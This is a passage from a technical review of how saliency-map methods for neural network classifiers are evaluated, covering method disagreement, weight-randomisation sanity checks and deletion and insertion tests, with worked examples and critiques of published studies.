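4. **Compare again.** Rerun any method that uses random samples until its own maps agree with each other, as Krishna and colleagues did. Then judge the agreement between methods against what chance would give.
5. **Intervene on what remains.** Choose a part that the two maps score differently, replace it, and measure the change in the output.

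In the product example, gradient times input scores input a at 2 and integrated gradients scores it at 1, although both methods use the same output, units and baseline of (0, 0). Setting inputs to zero shows which claim each set of scores supports. Setting only a to zero lowers the output by 2, which matches its gradient times input score. Setting both inputs to zero also lowers the output by 2, which matches the sum of the integrated gradients scores, whereas the gradient times input scores add up to 4.

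For Grad-CAM and HiResCAM at the same layer, the first three steps are easy, and any remaining difference in the unscaled maps arises because Grad-CAM averages the gradients. In the earlier example with a fully connected layer, setting positions to zero confirms the HiResCAM map. Grad-CAM and integrated gradients can't be fully matched, because Grad-CAM scores positions in a feature map, not pixels. If the question is about pixels, going straight to the last step is better.

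### Why agreement is not evidence of faithfulness

If two maps meant to measure the same effect differ, at least one is wrong, but agreement doesn't show that either is right. In the example with the fully connected layer, Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM give identical maps after rescaling, and both highlight the bottom-right region, which has no effect on the score.

A majority vote doesn't help either. In the earlier example of an output that stays flat once x reaches 1, the plain gradient, gradient times input and SmoothGrad with narrow noise would outvote integrated gradients, the only one of the four that gives the effect of setting x to 0. Some methods also duplicate each other, even when they look very different. Sarpong and Commey note that one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the network by fixed rules, gives the same scores as gradient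 times input in a ReLU network without added constants. Agreement between methods that go wrong for unrelated reasons would be stronger evidence, but finding out how they go wrong requires testing them against interventions.

Some researchers nevertheless look for regions on which methods agree. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares Grad-CAM, Score-CAM, integrated gradients and SHAP on blood smears from malaria patients. It rescales each map to the range 0 to 1, then finds where two maps differ and where both are high. Rescaling can create disagreement. If one map runs from −1 to 1 and another from 0 to 1, a region scoring 0 on both becomes 0.5 on the first and 0 on the second. Averaging maps can also mislead. In the product example, the average of the gradient and integrated gradients from (1, 0) is (1, 1.5), which doesn't correspond to any of the questions in the table.

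Herbinger and colleagues divide the data into regions where the methods give similar scores. For example, where x₂ is 1, the term 3x₁x₂ becomes 3x₁, so the two ways of measuring the effect of x₁ agree. The division shows which feature caused the disagreement. This approach suits tabular data better than photographs, because the value of a given pixel rarely means the same thing from one photograph to the next.

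### Training a network so that methods agree

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, change the network instead of the methods. They train it to minimize a weighted sum of the usual prediction error and a penalty for low correlation between the plain gradient and integrated gradients. They tested this on three tabular datasets with six or seven features each.

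On housing data, pairwise rank agreement between the plain gradient and integrated gradients rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not part of the training objective, rose from 56% to 79%. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on electricity data, and the networks remained more accurate than linear models on all three datasets.

To check whether the scores agreed only because they had become meaningless, the researchers added random, uninformative features. On the electricity data, LIME ranked at least one in its top five in 11.8% of cases after normal training and 9.1% after consensus training. For SmoothGrad on the bank data, the share fell from 43.1% to under 1%. The scores therefore still separated useful features from useless ones, but the test doesn't show whether they ranked the useful features correctly.

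Consensus training also made the networks closer to linear. Penalising large weights did too, but it hardly increased agreement, probably because the gradient and the contribution can rank features differently even in a linear function, as they did for 3a + 0.5b. To make them agree, training has to change which features the network relies on, or how strongly.

Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between methods doesn't alone make a network more interpretable, but they suggest using it as a sanity check. It is a poor check on a network whose training rewarded agreement. Training for agreement also doesn't help someone who has to explain a network already in use, because it produces a different network and leaves open which method was right about the old one.

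## Checking that a map depends on the trained network

A saliency map that explains a network should change when the network changes. Agreement between saliency methods can't show that their maps do this. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared several kinds of saliency map with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to the edge detector's output. The researchers therefore devised tests that replace what a network has learned with something random and measure how much its maps change.

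### Randomising the weights or the labels

There are three versions of the test:

1. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers, then those of the layer below as well, and continue until the whole network is random. Draw the map after each step.
2. Replace the weights of a single layer and keep all the others, to see which layers the map depends on.
3. Shuffle the labels of the training images and train a new network until it has memorised them. Compare its maps with those from a network that learned the correct labels.

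The networks trained on shuffled labels reached over 95% accuracy on their training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. If a method produces the same map for one of these networks as for one trained on the correct labels, that map can't explain how the correctly trained network recognises the class.

Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity between maps in four ways. They computed the rank correlation of the scores, once with their signs and once with absolute values. They also used a measure based on the direction of edges, and structural similarity (SSIM), which compares small patches of two pictures by their averages and by how their values vary together. To get a baseline for unrelated maps, they compared gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise. The average for each measure was within 0.002 of zero.

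### Which methods passed

The main weight tests used Inception v3, a photograph classifier, and several small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The researchers randomised Inception v3's weights in 17 steps.

| Method | Map after randomising the weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Changes substantially | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changes | Fail |
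| Guided Grad-CAM | Hardly changes | Fail |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signs change, outlines remain | Mixed |

Guided backpropagation's failure fits the evidence that it partly copies the image. For a network that estimated a child's age from an X-ray of the bones, the guided backpropagation picture was virtually indistinguishable from the one produced when all the network's weights were random. In Guided Grad-CAM, the fine detail evidently remains even when the Grad-CAM part changes.

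The label test gave similar results. Plain gradient maps changed a great deal, and Grad-CAM maps broke into more separate pieces. Guided backpropagation maps changed visibly but still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

The mixed result for gradient times input and integrated gradients comes from multiplying by the input. Take an image of six pixels, two black (0) and four white (1). Suppose the gradients at the white pixels are 1, 1, −1 and −1 in the trained network and 1, −1, 1 and −1 after randomisation. Gradient times input then gives 0, 0, 1, 1, −1, −1 before randomisation and 0, 0, 1, −1, 1, −1 after. The correlation between these two maps is 0, but the correlation between their absolute values is 1, so both maps show the same white shape when drawn without signs.

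Grad-CAM's pass is less clear-cut than the table shows. Randomising Inception v3 changed Grad-CAM's maps about as little, measured by structural similarity, as it changed the maps from the two methods that failed.

### The result depends on the task and the network

Even a correct map could look the same before and after randomisation. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out that the digit is the only thing to see in a picture of a handwritten digit, so a random network may also respond to it. They treat the task as a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the test uses. Their remedy is to include tasks in which the trained network should ignore part of what is visible.

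One such task paired photographs from two groups of five classes, such as an espresso and a baboon. A ResNet-18 trained to name only the object from the first group reached about 77% accuracy. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation each highlighted both objects when the network had random weights, but only the espresso when it was trained. Both methods also passed a test on digits with an added rectangle or circle, where one network had to name the digit and another the shape.

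These results refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the weights, but they don't show that it is a good choice. The evidence is a set of example pictures, with no measurements of their similarity. Training may also have made the convolutional layers stop passing on information about the baboon. Guided backpropagation would show that change even if it drew nearly the same picture for every class. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to separate methods, since both methods they tested pass once the task is suitable.

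The result of this check can depend as much on the network as on the task. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, to three object detectors, which are networks that draw boxes around objects and name them. They judged by eye how sensitive the maps for 15 images were to randomizing the weights, and gave higher scores for greater sensitivity. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD512. On Faster R-CNN, both versions of guided backpropagation scored 1 and both versions of integrated gradients scored 5. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLU units, so guided backpropagation is the same as the plain gradient on that network. A method's pass or fail on one network is therefore weak evidence about how it behaves on another.

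### Images and text

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of multiplying by the input. They computed integrated gradients with and without the usual factor for the difference between input and baseline. On Inception, structural similarity after randomisation was almost twice as high with the factor as without it.

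They then tested BERT, a transformer they had trained to separate positive from negative film reviews. The maps became dissimilar as soon as they randomised the top layer, with or without the factor. A word's embedding has no visible outline to preserve. A word's score is also a sum over all the numbers in its embedding, so positive and negative parts largely cancel.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues conclude that maps for text are more sensitive to randomisation than maps for images. Part of that difference may come from the measures, because they compared image maps using structural similarity and text maps using cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers. They also computed rank correlation, which fell to around zero for both. The experiments covered at most about ten inputs per model, so they show that an image result need not carry over to text but don't measure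 the difference precisely.

### Flaws in the comparison

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the test can reward noise. For two patches A and B at the same place in two maps, structural similarity is

SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where μ is a patch's average, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance between the patches, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If the patches are unrelated, σ_AB is zero and the second factor becomes C₂/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂). For scores between 0 and 1, C₂ is usually 0.0009. Two unrelated patches of noise with a variance of 0.08 each then give about 0.006, which counts as an excellent result. A method that ignored the network and returned fresh random numbers each time would pass.

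The formula also puts smooth maps at a disadvantage, because it can make them seem unchanged when they have changed. Two unrelated patches with a variance of 0.0001 each score 0.82, which counts as hardly any change. Adebayo and colleagues compared patches five pixels wide, and an enlarged Grad-CAM map barely varies over that distance, which probably explains why its structural similarity stayed so high. Regular patterns can also raise the score. Padmanabhan and colleagues attribute the high similarity of the guided backpropagation maps for Faster R-CNN to a checkerboard pattern in them.

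Binder and colleagues also object that randomising from the top leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no change to the upper layers can make the grass matter, so a faithful map should ignore it both before and after randomisation. Large values in the feature maps also tend to remain influential. Suppose every value in one group is at least ten times as large as every value in another group of the same size, and a unit sums all the values with random weights. They prove that when the group with larger values contributes a positive amount, the chance that the other group contributes more is at most about 3%.

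In a ResNet, the connections that add a layer's input to its output preserve still more of the network's original behaviour. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones and the map hardly changed. A completely different map would have been misleading, because the network had barely changed.

These objections weaken the test as a way of ranking methods. Binder and colleagues compared the test's ranking with the effect of blurring the highest-scoring regions, using 1,000 images and three networks. Guided backpropagation did much better in the blurring test than the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, although it does worse than all three under randomisation. Binder and colleagues recommend using randomisation only to check whether a map responds to the weights at all.

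The second objection does not overturn the finding that guided backpropagation failed the original experiment. The last step of the cascade randomised every layer, leaving nothing the network had learned, and the saliency map still hardly changed.

### What a repaired test looks like

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried two repairs. One, the smooth test, averages each map over noisy copies of the image before comparing, so that a method's own noise raises its score less. The results stabilised at about 50 copies. With averaging, plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed much less under randomisation, while guided backpropagation scored about the same as before. The largest gap in structural similarity between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on a ResNet-18. Either noise accounts for only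 a small part of the gap, or averaging does not remove enough of the noise.

Their efficient test avoids comparing the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts each map's scores into bins, computes the entropy of the resulting histogram, and reports the relative rise after randomising the whole network:

(entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

Entropy is −Σ p log p, where p is the share of scores in each bin. It is low when most scores fall into a few bins and high when they spread evenly. For example, if a map has 90% of its scores in one bin and 10% in another, its entropy is 0.33. If randomisation changes the shares to 50% each, the entropy rises to 0.69, and the test result is a relative rise of 1.13. The researchers expect a faithful map to become less orderly when the network is randomised.

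This test misses changes in position, because a histogram doesn't record where each score is. If the highlighted area moved from a dog to the grass and kept the same mix of scores, the result would be zero, the same as for an unchanged map. Hedström and colleagues compared ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset, and no method was consistently best.

A reasonable version of the test, drawing on all these criticisms, would go as follows:

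1. Use the network and the kind of input that the maps are meant to explain, and keep the class fixed.
2. Keep the signs of the scores. For Grad-CAM, this means comparing the maps before ReLU. Divide each map by the square root of its average squared score instead of stretching it to run from 0 to 1, because the highest and lowest scores vary almost arbitrarily between methods.
3. Randomise every layer, or start from the input and work upwards. Check that the class scores have changed too.
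4. Average the maps over noisy copies of the image, and repeat the test with several sets of random weights.
5. Run an edge detector and a random map through the same comparison. The edge detector should come out as unchanged, and the random map shows how low the measure can go.
6. Treat the result as a yes or no, and don't rank the methods that pass.

Where possible, one can add a task with two objects, like Yona and Greenfeld's, which also tests whether the map moves to the right object.

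### Comparing the effect on the map with the effect on the prediction

Randomisation compares a trained network with a useless one. *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction* (Karimi, Muandet and colleagues, 2023) instead compares trained networks with different hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate or activation function. These settings affect both the network's prediction for an image and the saliency map. If the map explains the prediction, changing a setting in a way that alters the prediction a lot should also alter the map a lot.

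They used an existing collection of 30,000 small convolutional networks for each of four image datasets. All had the same three-layer design and the same random seed, and their creators had drawn the hyperparameters at random, which lets the researchers treat the differences as effects of the settings. Karimi and colleagues kept the image fixed and compared networks that had one value of a setting, for instance one optimiser (the rule for updating weights during training), with networks that had another. They measured the difference between two predictions a and b as

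2 − 2 exp(−γ‖a − b‖²)

where ‖a − b‖ is the distance between them and γ is a scaling constant. The result is 0 for identical predictions and approaches 2 for very different ones. They applied the same formula to the maps and averaged over the remaining settings. Then they correlated the effects on the prediction with the effects on the map. As an ideal case, they used the prediction itself as the "explanation", which gives a correlation of 1.

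No method came close to that. For the plain gradient and integrated gradients, the correlation rose with the networks' accuracy but dropped in the most accurate 1%. The highest values for these two methods were around 0.5. Grad-CAM, which had passed the randomisation test, had a lower correlation than either.

The researchers also tried to separate the influence that runs through the prediction from the influence that bypasses it. They shuffled the predictions, recomputed the maps to explain the shuffled predictions, and repeated the correlation. They used the drop in correlation to estimate how much of the influence on the map passes through the prediction. As accuracy increased, this drop fell further short of the drop in the ideal case. For SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, most of the influence bypassed the prediction. Karimi and colleagues therefore conclude that the link between map and prediction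 is furthest from ideal in the better networks, which people are most likely to use.

That conclusion needs some qualification, because even the top 1% of networks were only 50% to 57% accurate on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers also set all negative scores to zero, so the comparison ignores any change in them. More importantly, the ideal case may not be the right standard. If one network recognises horses by their shape and another by a source tag in the corner of the photograph, faithful maps should differ even though both networks answer "horse". Accurate networks tend to give similar predictions, so they could more often reach the same answer for different reasons. A low correlation may therefore mean that the maps reflect irrelevant details of training, or that they correctly show networks reaching the same answer in different ways, and this measure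 can't distinguish between the two.

### Similar predictions with different maps

In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) examined networks that predict how authentic people find AI-generated images. They kept the weights of six existing image networks fixed and trained a small add-on to each to predict the average human rating of each of 1,367 images. They trained ten versions of every add-on and drew maps with Grad-CAM, LIME and a method that masks pixels.

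Several networks reached about 80% of the noise ceiling, which is the highest correlation one could expect given that the human raters don't fully agree. For most of the successful designs, the ten versions produced similar maps. But when the researchers averaged each design's ten maps, the averages generally agreed only weakly across designs, even between designs that predicted the ratings about equally well. The two VGG networks predicted the ratings mainly by tracking image quality, which is correlated with perceived authenticity, so their maps provide little information about authenticity itself.

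Weak agreement doesn't show that any of the maps is wrong. If two cues always occur together, one network can use the first and another the second, and their predictions will be identical. Correct maps of the two networks would then differ. However, a network that predicts people's ratings well may rely on cues that people ignore, so Re Depaolini and Hasson call such maps weak evidence about how people make these judgements. Combining several networks improved the predictions, but that doesn't show that the combined network uses the same cues as people.

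### What a pass proves

A method that passes a well-designed randomisation test produces maps that depend on the network's weights, but those maps can still mark the wrong region. Suppose someone turned every Grad-CAM map upside down. The rank correlation between the trained and random networks' maps would not change, because both maps would be rearranged in the same way. The upside-down version would pass whenever the original does, although it puts the evidence in the wrong half of the picture. Reversing the sign of every score would also leave the correlation unchanged. Grad-CAM itself passes, yet it highlights animals in a part of the image that the network cannot use.

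A clear failure is more informative. If the map stays the same when every weight in the network is randomized, while other methods' maps of the same images change by the same measure, the map can't be used to find faults in what that network has learned.

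## Checking a map by changing the image

We can test directly whether a map marks the right region by altering that region in the image and measuring how the output changes. The original Grad-CAM paper included such a test, but its conclusion was stronger than the result supported.

### The original comparison with occlusion

Occlusion scores a small patch of the image by covering it, usually with a flat colour, running the network again and recording how far the class score falls. Repeating this across the image gives a map with one value per position. Each value is the causal effect of replacing that patch with the chosen fill. A 224 by 224 pixel image contains 196 non-overlapping patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so even a coarse map takes 196 extra runs of the network.

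Selvaraju and colleagues judged faster methods against occlusion maps. They computed the rank correlation between each method's map and the occlusion map, and averaged it over 2,510 photographs of everyday objects from PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard dataset.

| Method | Rank correlation with occlusion |
|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| c-MWP (an earlier method that passes probabilities back through the network) | 0.220 |
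| CAM | 0.208 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.168 |

The Grad-CAM paper concludes that Grad-CAM is more faithful to the model than all existing methods. The order of its table supports a narrower claim about the five methods compared, but the agreement between Grad-CAM and occlusion maps is weak. If the scores follow bell curves, a rank correlation of 0.254 means that the two maps agree about which of two randomly chosen positions matters more in about 59% of cases, compared with about 56% for guided backpropagation and 50% for guessing. The Grad-CAM and occlusion maps look very similar in the paper's opening example, a picture of a cat and a dog, so that example is not typical.

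The gap between Grad-CAM and CAM is also hard to interpret. CAM works only on networks with a pooling head, so its figure presumably comes from a different classifier. A map of random numbers would have a correlation of about zero, which is an easy standard to beat. Photographers tend to put objects near the middle of the frame, so a fixed bright spot in the centre of every picture might beat it without using the network at all.

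A low correlation does not prove that Grad-CAM is wrong. Part of the disagreement could come from ReLU, which gives many positions in a Grad-CAM map the same score of zero, while an occlusion map still ranks them. Occlusion can also miss evidence that the network uses.

### A worked example with redundant patches

Suppose an image has four patches, a to d, and the probability of the predicted class is 0.9 if at least one of a and b is visible and 0.1 otherwise. Covering any single patch leaves the probability at 0.9, so occlusion gives all four patches a score of zero. A correct map that marked a and b would show no agreement with the occlusion map. Covering a and b together would lower the probability by 0.8, which is a reason to repeat occlusion with several patch sizes. But larger patches help only if the redundant parts are next to each other.

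Deletion and insertion tests partly avoid this problem, because they change more and more of the image. A deletion test goes as follows:

1. Rank the pixels or regions by their scores in the map.
2. Record the probability of the predicted class for the intact image.
3. Replace the highest-ranked few per cent and record the probability again. Continue down the ranking until the whole image has been replaced.
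4. Plot the probability against the share of the image removed, and compute the area under the curve.
5. Do the same with random orders and average the results.

An insertion test starts from the fully replaced image and restores the highest-ranked parts first. If the map ranks the important parts first, the probability should fall early under deletion, giving a small area, and rise early under insertion, giving a large one. The table shows both tests applied to the four patches.

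| Order | Probability after deleting 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 patches | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| c, d, a, b | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| a, c, d, b | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Average of all orders | 0.9, 0.9, 0.77, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The first order, which puts both important patches at the top, does better than chance on both tests, and the second does worse on both. The third comes from a map that highlights patch a but not patch b. It gets the best possible insertion area, because restoring a is enough to restore the prediction, and the worst possible deletion area, because the prediction lasts until b is removed at the end.

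If the class instead required both a and b, the same incomplete map would have the best deletion area and the worst insertion area. So when the two tests disagree, the map may highlight only part of the evidence. The direction of the disagreement suggests whether the missing part can substitute for the highlighted part or is needed along with it.

Both tests use only the order of the scores, so a map that scores four patches 100, 3, 2 and 1 gets the same result as one that scores them 4, 3, 2 and 1.

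They also usually track a probability, which can hide large changes in a confident network. Suppose a two-class classifier gives one class a probability of 0.9999, which means that its score is 9.2 higher than the other class's. Removing evidence that reduces this gap by 5 lowers the probability only to about 0.985. Plotting the difference between the scores would show the drop from 9.2 to 4.2.

### Average drop

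A cheaper measure, average drop, needs only one extra run per image. It comes from the Grad-CAM++ paper by Chattopadhyay and colleagues. One rescales the map to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies the image by it, so that the highlighted parts stay visible and the others fade out. If the class had a probability Y before masking and O after it, the drop for that image is

100 × max(0, Y − O) / Y

For example, if the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the drop is 33%. If the probability rises, the drop is zero, and the image counts towards a second figure, the share of images with increased confidence. A lower average drop is supposed to mean a better map.

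A map with a score of 1 everywhere leaves the image unchanged and has an average drop of zero, even though it doesn't show which part matters. Broad maps therefore have an advantage over narrow ones. A suitable control would be the same map with its regions shuffled, which keeps the size of the highlighted area but moves it to random places. Without a control, we can't tell whether a drop of 50% is good or bad.

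### Altered images are unlike the training data

The main objection to all these tests is that they run the network on pictures unlike those it was trained on, since training photographs rarely contain grey squares or thousands of missing pixels. When the output falls, the network may have lost evidence, or it may be responding badly to an unfamiliar picture. Akter and colleagues raise this objection and add that the replacement value, the choice of regions and the order of removal can all change the result. They treat such scores as complementary evidence of what a model relies on, not as a definitive measure.

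Networks can be very sensitive to image changes that target no particular region. Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *AgroVisNet*, trained a small network to identify diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd from photographs. They altered the test images in several ways, each at five strengths. Accuracy was 99.57% on the original images. Random noise reduced it to 67.33% at the third strength and 20.16% at the fifth, and brightening reduced it to 23.85% at the fifth. With blur, accuracy stayed above 90% up to the fourth strength. Replacing scattered pixels with a flat colour could therefore ruin such a network's prediction, regardless of where in the image the evidence was.

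The drop is still a real effect of that replacement, and it is the right measure for studying how the network handles damaged pictures. But it doesn't show how much the covered part contributed to the original answer. A control helps because it has similar damage, so the difference between the two drops is more likely to come from the choice of region.

The control deletions have to damage the image in the same way as the deletions guided by the map, though. Deleting the pixels that Grad-CAM ranks highest removes a connected area, while deleting pixels in random order leaves specks across the whole image. A fairer control uses either a random map, made on a grid as coarse as Grad-CAM's and enlarged by the same method, or the Grad-CAM map of a different image.

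### Retraining the network, or filling the gaps better

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) proposed one reply to the objection, ROAR (remove and retrain), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. ROAR deletes the highest-scoring pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on images with these gaps, a loss of accuracy should reflect lost information.

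On several large sets of photographs, many popular methods did no better than removing pixels at random. The exceptions were VarGrad and a version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients before averaging them. The retraining experiment by Kim and colleagues is consistent with these results.

Retraining produces a different network from the one the map describes. Suppose two parts of an image, *a* and *b*, both identify the class, and the original network uses only *a*. A correct map highlights *a*, and deleting *a* makes the original network fail. But a new network trained without *a* can learn to use *b* and be just as accurate. ROAR would then rate the correct map no better than a map that highlights an irrelevant corner. ROAR measures whether the highlighted pixels hold information about the class that the rest of the image lacks, so a poor result doesn't show that the map misrepresents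 the original network. ROAR also takes a lot of computation, because every method and every removal level requires a new round of training.

The shape of the gaps can carry information. If a map highlights exactly the outline of a horse, deleting those pixels leaves a grey horse-shaped hole, and a new network can learn to recognise the hole. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found that this leak strongly affects the results. Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), replaces each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, so the gaps are hard to detect. With ROAD, different versions of the test ranked the methods more consistently. ROAD also skips the retraining, so it tests the original network.

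This kind of filling almost restores a single missing pixel, because its neighbours usually have nearly the same colour, but it turns the middle of a large hole into a smooth blur. Deleting single pixels in random order therefore removes very little information at first, and a map made of connected regions can easily beat it. ROAD makes the filling less conspicuous, but it still needs a control with the same shapes as the map.

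### Opposite results for two similar networks

Two studies from 2026 applied the same tests to nearly identical networks and got opposite deletion results. One is the study of crop diseases, and the other is *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026), whose network recognises 38 hand signs. Ahmed and Syfullah worked on both. Both networks have four stages and just under 300,000 parameters, and each study tested the maps on 200 images.

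| Order | Sign language, deletion | Sign language, insertion | Leaf disease, deletion | Leaf disease, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 | 0.356 | 0.932 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 | 0.340 | 0.925 |
| Random | 0.211 | 0.605 | 0.225 | 0.902 |

For sign language, Grad-CAM was much better than a random order on both tests. This is fairly good evidence that its maps highlighted pixels the network relied on. A hand fills a small part of the picture, so deleting one connected region can remove most of the information about the sign. The comparison doesn't show how much of the success came from the network's gradients, because a simple program that finds hands might have done nearly as well.

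On leaves, Grad-CAM was slightly better than random on insertion and clearly worse than random on deletion. Mandal and colleagues explain that the leaf fills most of the frame and the signs of disease are spread across it, so removing a compact region leaves plenty of evidence. In the four-patch example, a map that found a and missed b had the same combination of results. On this reading, the highlighted region is enough to support the prediction, but the network also uses much evidence outside it.

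The random figures suggest another explanation, that the two tests used different replacement values. With the same replacement value, a random order should give the same area on both tests, as it did in the four-patch example, because deleting a random half of the pixels produces the same kind of image as restoring a random half. But the random areas were 0.225 and 0.902 for leaves, and 0.211 and 0.605 for hands. These gaps are too large for the replacement to have been the same, although both papers mention only a blurred baseline.

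Deletion tests commonly set pixels to a flat colour, and insertion tests commonly add them to a blurred copy. If the two studies did this, random deletion filled the leaf pictures with specks similar to the noise that the leaf network was so sensitive to. The random order would then have had a low deletion area because it damaged the whole picture, not because it removed the evidence the network relied on. Repeating the deletion test with random connected regions would show whether this is the reason.

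Mandal and colleagues regard insertion and average drop as the more informative measures for these pictures and conclude that the highlighted region contains the evidence the network uses. The support for this is thin, since the lead over random on insertion is only 0.03 and the random figure comes from 50 images instead of 200. Average drop was 41.52% for Grad-CAM and 61.62% for Grad-CAM++, with no figure for a random map. Their main worry was that the network might rely on the uniform background. A more direct test of that would be to replace the background, leave the leaf untouched and check whether the predictions stay the same.

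Average drop for sign language was 53.71% for Grad-CAM and 97.40% for Grad-CAM++. Masking raised the network's confidence in 7.50% of images with Grad-CAM and 0.50% with Grad-CAM++. Ahmed and Syfullah attribute the difference to map size, because the Grad-CAM++ maps cover mainly the fingers while the network uses the whole hand. This is plausible, and Grad-CAM also does better on the deletion and insertion areas. But a broader map would have had a lower average drop anyway, because it leaves more of the image visible.

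### The same classifier can score differently for each class

Results on brain scans also show why these scores need a control. For the classifier that Akter and colleagues trained without their extra objective, the Grad-CAM results differed greatly between the three tumour types.

| Tumour type | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Meningioma | 0.69 | 0.96 |
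| Glioma | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Pituitary | 0.07 | 0.43 |

The pituitary maps score best on deletion and the meningioma maps worst, but the order reverses on insertion. This pattern could arise even if the maps were equally good. If the classifier tends to answer "meningioma" when most of the scan is missing, the probability of meningioma would stay high whatever was removed, giving a large area under the curve on both tests. The probability of a pituitary tumour would always collapse, giving a small area on both. Testing each tumour type with a random order of removal and insertion would reveal such a default answer, but the study has no random control.

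The same problem affects comparisons between networks. The classifier trained with the extra objective may respond to damaged scans differently from the first one, so its deletion and insertion scores could have changed because of the classifier rather than its maps. Both scores rose, as expected if the second classifier stayed confident longer on damaged scans.

### Segmentation and lung scans

A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, so a map must explain a whole region of outputs. In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) summarised that region as the average probability of the target class inside the object's outline. They replaced the highest-scoring 20% of pixels within the outline with an average colour and measured the relative fall in that probability. For insertion, they started with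 an image filled with that colour and restored the same pixels. They compared four kinds of map on two collections of photographs.

| Map | Insertion gain, SBD | Insertion gain, VOC |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM adapted to segmentation | 0.281 | 0.123 |
| Gradient times feature map, without averaging | 0.226 | 0.060 |
| Occlusion on a 14 by 14 grid | 0.097 | 0.031 |
| Combination of the previous two | 0.114 | 0.074 |

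The occlusion map had the lowest insertion gain on both collections but the best deletion score. The deletion score is partly a result of how the map is made, since both the map and the test measure the effect of covering regions. The researchers' own method, the combined map, beat both gradient methods on deletion in every run that allowed the comparison, which is also unsurprising because it includes the occlusion map. The insertion gains varied a lot between runs (the 0.281 has a standard deviation of 0.196), and the study has no random control.

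Sakib and colleagues note that insertion tends to give broader maps higher scores, and they advise against basing a ranking on it alone. Mandal and colleagues instead gave more weight to insertion than to deletion. Each team preferred the measure on which the maps it was defending did better. Both have reasons for their choice, but it would be more convincing if made before seeing the results.

Results can also change with the network's design. Panboonyuen (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Always Believing*, applied Grad-CAM to five networks that classify lung CT scans: two ResNets, a DenseNet, an EfficientNet and a vision transformer. The evaluation combined overlap with tumours, the effect of altering the image, and the maps' consistency. Grad-CAM highlighted tumours well in most of the convolutional networks but was much less faithful for the transformer, and the highlighted areas varied substantially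 between networks.

Panboonyuen attributes the transformer's result to the way attention links distant parts of the image. But there are many ways to apply Grad-CAM to a transformer, and a poor result for one may not hold for the others. The results may also vary between networks because the networks use different parts of the scan, which would not be a fault in the maps. Only the tests that alter the image can distinguish these possibilities, so combining them with tumour overlap makes the overall result harder to interpret.

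### The best overlap with the object, but worse deletion scores

Overlap and deletion can rank the same maps in nearly opposite orders. In *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, Shu (2026) compared Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM with a new method that reconstructs an image from the network's channels, weighted by their importance to the class. The comparison used ConvNeXt-Base, a modern convolutional classifier, and pictures of birds and pets.

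Score-CAM's maps had the highest intersection over union with the animal, 0.576 for birds and 0.470 for pets. Shu's maps had 0.319 for birds, the lowest of the four methods, and 0.428 for pets, but they had the best deletion and insertion scores on both collections. They beat the next-best method on deletion by 24.5 percentage points for birds and 18.7 for pets, and on insertion by 13.4 and 7.1 points.

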